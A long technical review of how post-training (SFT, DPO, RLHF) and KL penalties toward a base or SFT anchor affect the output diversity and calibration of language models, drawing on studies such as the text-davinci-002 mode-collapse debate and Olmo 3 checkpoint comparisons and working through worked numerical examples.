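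To measure semantic diversity, researchers usually convert each response into a vector with Sentence-BERT, a model that gives texts of similar meaning similar vectors. The diversity score is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between pairs of vectors, so it is 0 when all the responses have the same vector. The Vendi score uses the same similarities to estimate an effective number of different responses. If 12 of 16 responses were identical, and the other four were identical to one another but unrelated to the first 12, the Vendi score would be 1.75, which is the exponential of the entropy of a 75–25 split.

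Measures of logical diversity use a classifier trained for natural language inference (NLI), which estimates whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. In one common version, the score is near 0 when the responses imply one another, near 1 when they are logically unrelated, and above 1 when they contradict one another on balance.

These measures can disagree. "The knight marries at dawn" and "At sunrise our hero weds" share almost no words but mean nearly the same thing. "The defendant is guilty" and "The defendant is not guilty" differ by one word and will probably get similar vectors, but they contradict each other.

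### The text-davinci-002 episode

Mode collapse is the concentration of a model's responses on one or a few types. Early claims about its cause relied on an OpenAI model whose training was not public. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (Janus, 2022) compared that model, text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions, with the base model davinci. text-davinci-002 repeatedly answered "Are bugs real?" by saying that the question had no one answer, often with a probability above 99 percent for each token. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favored 97. Rewording the request often changed which number text-davinci-002 favored, but that number usually had a probability of 10 to 70 percent.

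A higher temperature didn't restore the variety. At 1.4 the replies about bugs hardly changed, and at 1.9 they soon became nonsense. Kadavath and colleagues had repaired an RLHF policy's calibration with a temperature of 2.5, but they had to correct only the probabilities of a few answer options. In free text, one unlikely token can spoil everything after it. Janus also edited replies partway through and found that text-davinci-002 often returned to the same final sentence, which we would have no particular reason to expect from a uniformly sharpened base model.

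The post originally blamed RLHF in its title. Several sources then told Janus that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. According to a comment on *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, the post that announced the correction, OpenAI described the method as supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on human demonstrations and on model responses that raters had scored 7 out of 7. This made SFT the suspected cause of the collapse. However, according to another comment, Jan Leike of OpenAI said that the highly rated responses came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few, if any, from base models. If some of those models had been trained with RLHF, SFT could have copied a collapse that RLHF had caused.

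A later post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. This model did not collapse to 97, and the base model did not have consistently higher entropy than the tuned models on a handful of prompts for random numbers. The post suggests that a KL penalty towards the base model kept the entropy up. However, InstructGPT's anchor was an SFT model, and the post gives no evidence that OpenAI used a different kind of anchor for text-davinci-003.

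Commenters objected that next-token entropy was the wrong measure. One recalled Paul Christiano's example of a model whose stories all ended in a wedding party, and said it could still have ordinary token entropy throughout. The same commenter found text-davinci-003 much more repetitive than text-davinci-002 at writing poems, and said it kept rhyming when told not to. The post's author replied that they had tried using OpenAI's embeddings to compare whole responses, but gave up because the embeddings often placed similar responses far apart.

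Nobody outside OpenAI could settle the argument, because the training data, the intermediate models and the anchors were all private. Later researchers avoided this problem by training their own models or by using model families with a published checkpoint for each training stage.

### SFT and RLHF on the same summarization task

Kirk and colleagues compared their LLaMA-7B SFT model with the PPO policy anchored to it at a β of 0.05. They sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 Reddit posts at a temperature of 1. Per-input diversity was much lower after PPO, as measured by both EAD and Sentence-BERT distance, but logical diversity did not differ meaningfully. The trends were the same for Meta's OPT models, which the team trained in five sizes from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters.

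Across-input diversity also fell, but by much less. To test whether selecting for high reward caused the drop, the team had the SFT model write 16 summaries of each post and kept the one the reward model scored highest. This uses the same reward model as PPO but leaves the SFT model's weights unchanged. The selected summaries were at least as diverse across posts as ordinary SFT summaries, in both EAD and Sentence-BERT distance. At least part of the drop therefore came from PPO training itself rather than from selecting for high reward.

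Kirk and colleagues also trained policies with β at 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0. Per-input diversity fell as β rose, even though a higher β should keep the policy closer to the more diverse SFT model. Summary quality generally fell too, as expected from a stronger penalty. They don't explain the drop in diversity. The objective gives no obvious reason for it, so the policies trained with a high β may have ended up far from the best solution to that objective.

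The comparison leaves out the base model and may not extend beyond summarization. The team saw no meaningful difference between SFT and RLHF in initial tests on general instructions. They suspect that their measures, which suit short texts, work poorly on long responses, and that RLHF models' longer responses further distort the comparison.

### Three lines of training from one base model

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured the missing stage in Olmo 3, whose developers publish checkpoints after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The researchers compared 13 models with 7 billion parameters each on 15 tasks, including summarization, math, code, story writing and questions about contested values. They sampled 16 responses to each prompt and removed any chain of thought, so the scores cover only the final answers.

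The models belong to three lines of training that start from the same base model:

- The Think line learned to reason step by step from about 2.3 million examples written by two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and reinforcement learning followed.
- The Instruct line went through the same three stages, but its SFT used about 2.2 million examples without reasoning traces, drawn from a wider range of sources.
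- The RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with no SFT or DPO. There are six of them, trained with different rewards.

Semantic diversity changed as follows, in percent of the base model's value and averaged over the 15 tasks:

| | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
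| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

The Vendi score fell from about 3.4 for the base model to about 1.8 for the finished assistants, but lexical diversity often rose. In story writing, the Think line's EAD rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its Sentence-BERT distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The finished model's stories were more alike even though their wording was more varied, so someone measuring only lexical diversity would have concluded that tuning made the stories more diverse.

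Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between Think and Instruct to the SFT data. Two teachers with related training write similar responses, and a model that imitates them learns that narrow range. But the Instruct line's SFT started from the Think line's SFT model, not the base model, and it restored a median of 40 percent of the diversity that model had lost. This is good evidence that SFT on broader data can widen a narrowed model, but it doesn't show how much diversity the base model would have kept if it had been trained directly on the same data.

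DPO removed more diversity from the Instruct line, which had more left, and both lines finished at about the same level. In these two cases, the SFT data affected when diversity was lost more than how much was lost overall.

The averages hide large differences between tasks. These are Sentence-BERT distances for five of them:

| Task | Base | Think after SFT | Instruct after SFT | Instruct after DPO | RL-Zero, math rewards |
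|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story writing | 0.540 | 0.240 | 0.276 | 0.225 | 0.543 |
| Contested values (PRISM) | 0.408 | 0.100 | 0.141 | 0.096 | 0.393 |
| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.279 | 0.083 | 0.223 | 0.075 | 0.201 |
| Predicting a program's output | 0.239 | 0.095 | 0.218 | 0.068 | 0.222 |
| Grade-school math | 0.172 | 0.061 | 0.105 | 0.141 | 0.154 |

On stories and contested values, most of the diversity loss had occurred by the end of SFT, even for the Instruct model. On news summaries and program outputs, DPO caused most of the loss. On grade-school math, DPO raised the Instruct model's diversity, and reinforcement learning then cut it to 0.078.

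The RL-Zero models kept most of the base model's diversity, but also most of its weaknesses. Their accuracy on grade-school math was 50 to 61 percent, compared with 56 percent for the base model, 80 percent for Instruct and 93 percent for Think. In comparisons judged by a language model, their stories were no better than the base model's, while the finished assistants' stories beat the base model's more than 97 percent of the time. RL-Zero may have stayed diverse partly because it changed the responses so little. Its training had no KL penalty, so an anchor can't explain the result.

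Diversity also varied with the type of reward. The RL-Zero model trained on instruction-following rewards kept 99 percent of the base model's diversity on average, and one trained on code rewards kept 88 percent.

Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before answering makes the Think models' answers more uniform. They forced the models to answer directly and report that this did not restore diversity on any task. Their table supports this for most tasks but not for summarization. For summaries of Reddit posts, the final Think model's diversity rose from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. Quality fell sharply on news summaries, so some of the added diversity there may have come from bad summaries. Still, reasoning before answering seems to account for more of the loss of diversity in summarization than they acknowledge.

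All the models have 7 billion parameters and come from one family, so larger models could behave differently. The team sampled at a temperature of 0.6, although the developers recommend 1.0 for the base model. A low temperature makes every model's output less varied and may not affect them all equally. The experiment compared training data only across existing model lines, which also differ in several other ways.

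### Lost errors and lost alternatives

A base model's responses vary partly because many of them are wrong. If tuning removes only the wrong ones, measured diversity falls but users lose nothing of value. To test for this, Karouzos and colleagues took six tasks with checkable answers and computed semantic diversity once for all 16 responses and once for the correct ones alone. Any drop among the correct responses reflects a real loss of alternatives.

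The share of the drop that remained was 83 percent for instructions with checkable constraints, 57 to 64 percent for math, 38 percent for one set of short programming problems (MBPP) and less than 10 percent for another (HumanEval). For HumanEval, nearly all the lost variety had come from programs that didn't work.

When a model loses alternative answers, developers gain less from sampling many answers and taking the most common one. On grade-school math, this vote raised the base model's accuracy from 56 to 80 percent but added only 0.4 points for the Think model, which was already at 93 percent and gave nearly the same answer every time. Because high accuracy leaves little room for improvement, it is fairer to compare models with similar initial accuracy. On algebra problems, an RL-Zero model and the Think model without its reasoning were both right about 49 percent of the time. The RL-Zero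 model's correct responses were twice as diverse, and voting added 15 points to its accuracy, compared with 7 for the Think model.

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, argue that a measure of diversity should count only responses that are good enough to use. They gave models 108 open-ended programming tasks, each of which described the inputs of a function but not what the function should do. Each model wrote 32 programs per task. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned a result on every test input, and two programs counted as the same if they gave identical outputs throughout. The team calls the result effective semantic diversity, and its simplest form is

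(number of distinct valid programs) / (number of programs written)

Suppose a base model writes 32 programs, of which 8 are valid and 7 of those are distinct. It scores 7/32, or 0.22. Suppose a tuned model also writes 32 programs, of which 28 are valid and 14 of those are distinct. It scores 14/32, or 0.44, even though half of its valid programs are duplicates.

The real models showed the same pattern. Across Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, every kind of post-training raised effective semantic diversity above the base model's level. Models trained with reinforcement learning scored well above SFT models, while the advantage of DPO over SFT was not statistically significant for code. Among valid programs alone, preference-tuned models produced more duplicates than SFT models, but they scored higher overall because many more of their programs were valid.

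The team repeated the test on 100 creative writing prompts, with a language model judging the stories' quality and similarity. Preference-tuned models again had higher effective diversity than SFT and base models, but much lower diversity without the adjustment for quality. The result depends heavily on how the judge scores quality, because a judge that gives higher scores to the usual assistant style will discount a base model's more unusual stories.

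These results weaken the first premise but don't refute it. A user who wants the most usable responses from a fixed number of samples is often better off with the tuned model. However, the base model's valid responses are still more varied relative to their number, at least on several of the tasks that Karouzos and colleagues examined. A base-model anchor could help preserve that variety, but it would also tend to preserve the base model's errors.

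### Why SFT narrows some models and widens others

The SFT loss is lowest when a model matches the frequencies in its demonstrations. If the demonstrations vary as much as human responses do, a model that learns them well should too. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) work out what happens when a model has learned them imperfectly.

Their measure is the collision probability, the chance that two independent responses to the same prompt are identical:

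C(π) = Σ π(y)²

The inverse of the collision probability is another version of the effective number of answers. In the fruit example, the base model has a collision probability of 0.30, which gives 3.3 effective answers. The SFT model has 2.4 effective answers, and the model after preference optimization has 1.4.

Suppose p is the target distribution from which the demonstrations come, and several teams each fine-tune a model on their own sample of it. If b is the difference between the average of their models and the target, the average model's excess collision probability is

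E[C(model)] − C(p) = variance + ‖b‖² + 2 p·b

The variance measures how much the fitted models differ from one another. Neither the variance nor the squared bias ‖b‖² can be negative, so both push towards too little diversity. The last term can have either sign.

Suppose 70 percent of people answer "yes" to a question and 30 percent answer "no". The collision probability is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. With small samples, half of the teams might get a model that answers "yes" 90 percent of the time, and the other half a model that answers "yes" 50 percent of the time. The models are right on average, so b is zero. But their average collision probability is (0.82 + 0.50)/2 = 0.66, so on average they are less diverse than people, only because of random error. A model that hasn't learned anything yet and answers 50–50 has a collision probability of 0.50, so it is too diverse.

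Skobelev and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning four Gemma and Qwen models, with 2 to 4 billion parameters, on answers to three large opinion surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of the models typically had a collision probability 1.6 to 2.9 times that of the people they were meant to imitate. After fine-tuning on more than about 3,000 examples, all four came within 10 percent of the human level on every survey. The fourth model, Qwen3.5-2B, started close to the human level, and fine-tuning on small amounts of data moved it further away. On one survey its collision probability rose to 2.2 times the human value before it recovered.

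For programming problems, the team measured how similar the programs were in structure. By this measure, the two Qwen models started out more diverse than human programmers, and the two Gemma models started out less diverse. SFT on human solutions moved all four closer to the human level.

The paper calls its starting models base models, but most of them had already been instruction-tuned. Its experiments therefore show that SFT can restore diversity in a finished assistant, and they provide little evidence about SFT on a model fresh from pretraining. They also used many human answers to the same question, whereas an ordinary SFT dataset usually has one response per prompt, often written by another language model. Such responses may vary far less than human answers do, and learning them more accurately would make a model less diverse than people are.

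This narrowing also appears during SFT on reasoning tasks, where it lowers pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right. A model that solves every problem half of the time has a pass@1 of 50 percent and a pass@10 of 99.9 percent. A model that always solves 70 percent of the problems and never solves the rest scores 70 percent on both. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (2025) reports that as SFT proceeds, pass@1 improves while pass@k quickly gets worse, and that reinforcement learning doesn't restore pass@k. The paper attributes the fall to the model converging on a single line of reasoning and a single answer for each problem.

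Olmo 3 doesn't show such a decline relative to its base model. Karouzos and colleagues report that pass@16 on algebra problems was 76 percent for the base model, 79 percent for Think after SFT and 83 percent for Instruct after SFT. The two results are compatible because pass@k can peak early in SFT and then fall without dropping below its starting value. The Olmo 3 results show that a model can lose much of its semantic diversity without solving fewer problems in 16 attempts.

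### Whether a prompt can bring the variety back

A narrow default would matter less if models could still answer differently when users asked them to. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether models keep this ability, which they call steerability. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, with each option reflecting one side of a cultural difference, such as individualism versus collectivism. They trained models to choose one side and then instructed them to answer from the other.

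The team ran SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama-3.1. Under SFT, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions when the prompt named no perspective. As training continued, they also lost the ability to answer from the other side when told to. The same happened with DPO and RLHF, and on topics the training questions had not covered. Steerability also declined when the models wrote free-form answers, but later.

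Most of the failures occurred because the models could no longer tell which option matched the requested perspective, not because they refused. When the team briefly trained the Llama-3.1 models to recognize the matching option, recognition and steerability both rose from near zero to over 90 percent, and the models mostly kept their trained default. The ability was therefore easy to restore, but the recovery may have looked more complete than it was because the recognition prompts closely resembled the steering prompts.

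In the RLHF and DPO runs by Dierking and colleagues, a weaker KL penalty towards the starting model led to a greater loss of steerability after the same number of steps. The penalty was therefore protective, as expected, whereas in the sweep by Kirk and colleagues a stronger penalty came with less diversity. Dierking and colleagues could compute the penalty exactly in their RLHF runs because each question had only two possible answers, while Kirk and colleagues had to estimate it from sampled summaries. This could explain the different results, but so could the differences in tasks and in what the two teams measured.

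The experiment exaggerates ordinary post-training, since the training signal pushed each model towards one side. The team added disagreement only in some RLHF runs, by reversing the preferred answer on 25 or 45 percent of the training questions. The models had also already been through pretraining and, at least for GPT-4.1 mini, assistant training. Even so, the experiment shows that SFT alone can remove responses that a user explicitly asks for. An anchor trained this way would do little to preserve those responses.

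### How much diversity an SFT anchor still has

The Olmo 3 measurements show roughly how much diversity each anchor could preserve. A policy that stayed exactly at the Instruct line's SFT model would have about half of the base model's semantic diversity in story writing and about a third on contested values. Only the base model still has the rest. On news summaries, the SFT model has 80 percent of the base model's diversity, so it would be nearly as good an anchor for preserving diversity there.

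These shares depend on the SFT data. The Think line's SFT model, trained on the outputs of two teacher models, has only 30 percent of the base model's diversity on news summaries. Developers could presumably preserve more diversity in the SFT model by collecting many different responses to each prompt, especially if they start from the base model rather than one that has already lost diversity. No one has tested this while holding the base model, the amount of data and the later training stages fixed.

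An SFT model that is a good anchor for calibration may still be a poor one for diversity. Zephyr's SFT model was still well calibrated on questions with short answers, but that doesn't show how much its stories vary. Neither Kirk and colleagues nor Karouzos and colleagues measured calibration, so it remains unclear whether calibration and diversity usually disappear at the same stage of a training run.

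## What a KL penalty preserves from its anchor

The second premise is that a KL penalty preserves the anchor's properties in the policy. A policy that is optimal for the KL-penalized objective keeps the anchor's relative probabilities for responses with equal rewards. When rewards differ, it can lose most of the anchor's properties, depending on β.

### The optimal policy

For a single prompt, the objective is

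Σ π(y) [ r(y) − β ln (π(y)/π_ref(y)) ]

Multiply each of the anchor's probabilities by exp(r(y)/β), then divide by the total, Z, so that the results sum to 1. This gives a new policy:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β ln [π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β ln Z. With this expression in place of r(y), the objective becomes

β ln Z − β·KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the only optimal policy.

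In the fruit example, the reward is 1 for "apple" and 0 for every other fruit, and β is 1. With the SFT model as the anchor, the optimal policy gives "apple" a probability of 0.80 and scores 0.71, slightly above the tuned policy's 0.69 in the first table. With the base model as the anchor, the optimal policy gives "apple" a probability of 0.64.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula as Bayes' rule. The anchor is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the optimal policy is the posterior. A high β weakens the evidence, so the posterior stays closer to the prior. With no penalty, the best policy gives all its probability to the highest-scoring response, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. The paper therefore credits the KL penalty with preserving the original model's fluency and diversity.

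The Bayesian reading doesn't guarantee calibration, because unsound evidence can produce a miscalibrated posterior. If the reward multiplies the odds of an answer by 7, the policy's confidence in that answer rises as much as it would after an observation that is seven times as likely when the answer is right as when it is wrong. But a new question from a user doesn't come with such an observation.

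### The ratio rule

Dividing the optimal probabilities of two responses, a and b, cancels Z:

π*(a)/π*(b) = [π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)] · exp( [r(a) − r(b)]/β )

At the optimum of the KL-penalized objective, the odds between two responses are the anchor's odds multiplied by exp(Δr/β), where Δr is the difference in their rewards and β is the weight of the penalty. The multiplier is 1 at every β if the rewards are equal, 2.7 if they differ by β, and about 22,000 if they differ by 10β.

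The rule fits an experiment described earlier, in which He and colleagues ran DPO on pairs that differed only in format and found that the model stayed calibrated. Those preferences didn't favor any answer over another, so the rule predicts that the odds between answers would stay the same.

The rule also applies to types of response if all responses of a type earn the same reward. If stories that end in a wedding earn a bonus, they become more common, but their wording stays as varied as it was under the anchor. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) applies a similar analysis to problem-solving strategies and argues that their rewards are unlikely to be exactly equal in practice.

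### A question type with a 70 percent answer

Consider again the questions to which "yes" is the right answer 70 percent of the time. The base model gives "yes" a probability of 0.70, which is perfectly calibrated. Suppose that SFT has raised this to 0.90. With a reward of 1 for a right answer, as before, "yes" earns 0.4 more than "no" on average. The optimal policies then give "yes" these probabilities:

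| β | Odds multiplied by | Base model as anchor | SFT model as anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.740 | 0.917 |
| 0.2 | 7.4 | 0.945 | 0.985 |
| 0.05 | 2,981 | 0.9999 | above 0.9999 |

At β = 0.2, both policies are badly overconfident. Confidence exceeds the true rate by 0.245 with the base anchor and by 0.285 with the fine-tuned anchor, so the base anchor's advantage in calibration error has shrunk from 0.20 to 0.04.

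The two anchors differ more clearly in cross-entropy loss. Before preference optimization, the average loss on these questions is 0.61 for the base model and 0.76 for the SFT model. Afterwards, it is 0.91 with the base anchor and 1.27 with the SFT anchor, so the gap grows from 0.15 to 0.36. The odds of "yes" remain 3.9 times higher under the SFT anchor, and cross-entropy penalizes confident errors heavily. A developer who uses the probabilities to weigh rare but serious errors may therefore still benefit from the base anchor, even when the ECE hardly differs.

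Rewards for correctness can also produce nearly uniform sharpening. At β = 0.2 and with a calibrated anchor, a temperature of 3.4 would restore the original probabilities for this question type. The temperature would be 3.5 for types where the favored answer is right 60 percent of the time, and 2.8 where it is right 90 percent of the time. A single temperature would therefore correct most of the distortion, much as a temperature of 2.5 did for Anthropic's RLHF policy. That policy's reward was based on human preferences, though, so the resemblance may be a coincidence.

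### Four equally good answers

Suppose a prompt has four equally good answers, and the base model gives them probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. That is equivalent to 3.6 effective answers, measured as the exponential of the entropy. Suppose also that SFT has narrowed the distribution to 0.85, 0.10, 0.04 and 0.01, or 1.7 effective answers. If all four answers earn the same reward, the optimal policy under each anchor has the same distribution as the anchor, so the policy anchored to the base model keeps all of the base model's advantage in diversity.

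Now suppose the reward model gives the first answer a bonus of 0.2, and β is 0.05. The odds of that answer rise by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. Its probability becomes 0.97 with the base anchor and 0.997 with the SFT anchor, and the effective number of answers falls to 1.16 and 1.02, respectively. The other three answers are about eight times as common with the base anchor as with the SFT anchor, but a user who asks ten times will usually see only the first answer with either one.

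A more varied anchor doesn't always produce a more varied policy. If the same bonus goes to the fourth answer, the base-anchored policy gives that answer a probability of 0.86 and has 1.7 effective answers. The SFT-anchored policy has 2.6, because the bonus partly offsets the SFT model's strong preference for the first answer. Still, preference optimization probably reinforces SFT's preferences more often than it opposes them, since both methods usually aim at the same style of response.

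### Exchanging one anchor for another

The KL penalty has two parts, which *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) separates:

−KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π) + Σ π(y) ln π_ref(y)

The first part is a bonus for entropy and doesn't depend on the anchor. The second is an average over the policy's own responses, just like the expected reward. An anchor therefore acts as an extra reward of β ln π_ref(y), and replacing one anchor with another changes only this term:

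E[r] − β·KL(π ‖ π_SFT) = E[ r + β ln (π_SFT/π_base) ] − β·KL(π ‖ π_base)

Anchoring to the SFT model is the same as anchoring to the base model and adding a bonus for every response that SFT made more likely. In the first table, SFT changed the odds of "apple" over "banana" from 4:3 to 3:1, so the SFT anchor gives "apple" a bonus of 0.81β relative to "banana". At β = 0.05, the bonus is 0.04, so a reward difference of 0.2 between the two fruits has five times as much influence as the choice of anchor. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the bonus is 0.016.

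The same bonus applies to all the behavior that makes the SFT model an assistant. Suppose the base model responds to "Name a fruit." with a fruit 5 percent of the time and otherwise continues the worksheet, while the SFT model names a fruit 99 percent of the time. The SFT anchor then adds a bonus of 7.5β for answering. A base-anchored policy gets no such bonus. To name a fruit 99 percent of the time, it must move at least 2.9 nats from its anchor, which adds a penalty of at least 2.9β to the objective. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as the general role of the KL term, which penalizes the policy for raising the probability of responses that are unlikely under the reference.

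Whether a base-anchored policy can afford this depends on the rewards. Suppose that continuing the worksheet earns 0, any fruit earns 1, and "apple" earns 1.2. With the fruit probabilities from the first table, the optimal policies are:

| β | Base anchor: names a fruit | Base anchor: effective number of fruits | SFT anchor: names a fruit | SFT anchor: effective number of fruits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
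| 1 | 13% | 3.5 | 99.7% | 2.7 |
| 0.2 | 93% | 2.7 | above 99.9% | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | above 99.9% | 1.9 | above 99.9% | 1.4 |
| 0.05 | above 99.9% | 1.2 | above 99.9% | 1.1 |

At every β, the base-anchored policy names a wider range of fruits than the SFT-anchored one, but the β that preserves most of this variety also stops the policy from becoming a reliable assistant. A developer who wants 2.7 effective fruits can anchor to the base model at β = 0.2 and get worksheets 7 percent of the time, or anchor to the SFT model at β = 1 and almost never get one. However, the higher β limits what the policy can learn from the reward. Comparing the two anchors at the same β therefore favors the base model on diversity and the SFT model on usefulness. A fair comparison would first match the policies on either diversity or usefulness.

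The base anchor works best when the reward for behaving as an assistant is much larger than the reward differences among good responses. A β between these two sizes can then make the policy behave as an assistant while keeping most of the base model's variety. If the bonus for "apple" were only 0.02, a β of 0.1 would preserve nearly all of that variety, and the policy would still name a fruit more than 99.9 percent of the time.

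Some recipes set a target KL divergence from the anchor instead of fixing β. According to Lambert, the first work to apply RLHF to language models did this with a controller that adjusted β by up to 2 percent per step, raising it when the divergence was above the target and lowering it when the divergence was below. With a base model as the anchor, learning to answer would use 2.9 nats of the target in this example, leaving less for other changes.

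### Whether the optimal policy is already collapsed

Korbak and colleagues distinguish training that fails because the optimal policy is undesirable from training that fails to reach the optimal policy. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the loss of diversity is largely the first kind of failure. They call a policy diverse only if it gives every high-reward response a high probability. They say common settings make the optimal policy collapse by this standard, even with unlimited computing power and perfect optimization.

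Their first step is sound, because raising the rewritten objective is the same as reducing KL(π ‖ π*). A successful run therefore produces a policy about as diverse as π*.

When β is low, a small difference in reward becomes a large difference in probability. If two responses are equally likely under the anchor and their rewards differ by 0.1, a β of 0.001 makes the higher-reward response e¹⁰⁰ (more than 10⁴³) times as likely as the other. GX-Chen and colleagues confirmed the pattern by training a small distribution over 100 tokens. At a low β it collapsed onto the token with the highest reward, and at a high β it covered more of the good tokens but also gave more probability to bad ones.

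*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula. It argues that if the anchor gives every response some probability, the optimal policy does too, and so it "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution". The premise is correct, but a response with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ will never appear in practice.

How often this case arises depends on how large β is relative to the reward differences among good responses. A β of 0.001 is more typical of training with verifiable rewards, where all right answers usually get the same reward. RLHF runs such as InstructGPT's have used larger values, but their reward models rarely give two responses the same score. In a chat experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues, the average reward rose from 10.9 to about 15 during training. On that scale, two good responses could plausibly differ by a whole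 point, which at β = 0.05 multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-scoring one by almost 500 million.

The argument is weaker for equal rewards. The published version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), lists equal verifiable rewards among the settings in which the optimal policy tends to concentrate on a single region. By the ratio rule, this happens only if the anchor already strongly favors one right answer. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that, with equal rewards, lowering β can't make a rare right answer more common relative to the others. It also can't make that answer relatively rarer. As β approaches zero, the optimal policy becomes the anchor with its wrong answers removed. The case for choosing a varied anchor is therefore strongest when rewards are equal, because the anchor alone determines the mix of right answers.

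When both the rewards and the anchor's probabilities differ, one value of β makes two responses equally likely:

β = [r(a) − r(b)] / [ln π_ref(b) − ln π_ref(a)]

In one of the team's simulations, the better response had a reward of 1.0 and a log-probability of −5.95 under the anchor, while the more common response had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05. The two should be equally likely at β = 0.25/1.90 = 0.13, and the policy did switch from the common response to the better one between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. With many good responses, no single β can balance every pair, so the team's remedy, MARA, adjusts the rewards to make all good responses equally likely.

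Reversing the KL divergence is another possible response to collapse, because many researchers expect the forward version, KL(anchor ‖ policy), to preserve variety. GX-Chen and colleagues show that its optimal policy has a different form:

π*(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

The constant Λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Answers with equal rewards again keep the same odds relative to each other as under the anchor. In the four-answer example with the base anchor, a bonus of 0.2 and β = 0.05, the first answer has probability 0.87 under the forward penalty and 0.97 under the usual one. As β falls, the probabilities of the other answers shrink roughly in proportion to β instead of exponentially. At β = 0.001 their combined probability is only 0.3 percent, so the forward penalty reduces the collapse at low β but does not prevent it.

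### Drift on the way to the optimum

The same team asked Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 at random and rewarded either answer equally. The optimal policy would keep the anchor's odds, but with β between 0.001 and 0.03, all but one of the ordinary runs collapsed to a single answer. Most chose 1, the likelier answer before training, but some chose 2. Something in the training process must have moved the policies away from the anchor's odds.

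Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a mechanism. They consider a policy that chooses among a few outcomes through a softmax, the function that turns a model's raw scores into probabilities, and train it by small gradient steps to raise the average reward. The odds between outcomes i and j then change at the rate

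d/dt ln(p_i/p_j) = p_i·a_i − p_j·a_j

Here a_i is the advantage of outcome i, its reward minus the policy's average reward. If two right answers have the same positive advantage, the more common one gains probability faster, because the policy samples it more often. As its lead grows, so does the difference between their rates.

Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable, even with equal rewards and whatever the optimization algorithm, but their equation supports a narrower claim. The drift slows as wrong answers disappear and stops if every remaining answer is right, because all the advantages are then zero. If a policy starts with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.20 on two right answers and 0.50 on a wrong one, solving the equations shows that the split between the right answers goes from 60:40 to 83:17 by the time the wrong answer is down to 1 percent. It reaches 93:7 when the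 wrong answer is at 0.1 percent, which is a large distortion in a run that most developers would consider successful.

The drift also depends on the training algorithm. Natural-gradient methods adjust each step for how strongly it changes the policy's probabilities. Under these methods, the log-odds between two answers change at the rate r(i) − r(j), so equal rewards cause no drift. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) studies a KL penalty under this kind of training and finds that it shifts probability between right and wrong answers while keeping the ratios within each group constant. The drift that Sinha and colleagues describe therefore depends on using ordinary gradient steps on a softmax, which are closer to common practice, and not only on maximizing expected reward.

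Random sampling also causes drift. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) analyze a model that finds paths through a network of nodes. They prove that once the model makes no errors, further training without a KL penalty makes its choices less even on average, or at best leaves them unchanged. Each update raises the probability of whichever valid step the model happened to sample, and these random gains don't cancel out. This could explain why some policies in the experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues settled on 2. However, the proof assumes that every correct answer gets a positive update. Under GRPO, a group of answers that are all correct produces no reward-driven update, because every reward equals the group's average.

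A KL penalty opposes both kinds of drift. It replaces each reward with r(i) − β ln(p_i/π_ref(i)), and a policy that gives every answer nonzero probability stops changing only when this quantity is the same for all answers. This happens only at π*, where the odds between equally rewarded answers match the anchor's. But the penalty's effect can be very weak. In the three-answer example, if the anchor is the initial policy, the penalty at the 83:17 stage favors the rarer right answer by 1.2β. At β = 0.001, that is about a thousandth of the reward for a right answer, so training can easily end before the odds recover.

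Sinha and colleagues tested their theory on tasks with many valid answers, using Gemma-3 4B Instruct and a KL penalty towards the original model. Samples from the GRPO policies covered 16 percent of the valid causal graphs, 32 percent of the valid 3D structures and 10 percent of the valid Boolean expressions. When they divided each reward by the outcome's share of the sampled group, coverage rose to 44, 90 and 61 percent. This correction aims to make valid answers equally likely, not to preserve the anchor's odds. The gains show that the reward signal affects diversity, but the results table has no row for the model before training, so they don't show how much diversity GRPO had removed.

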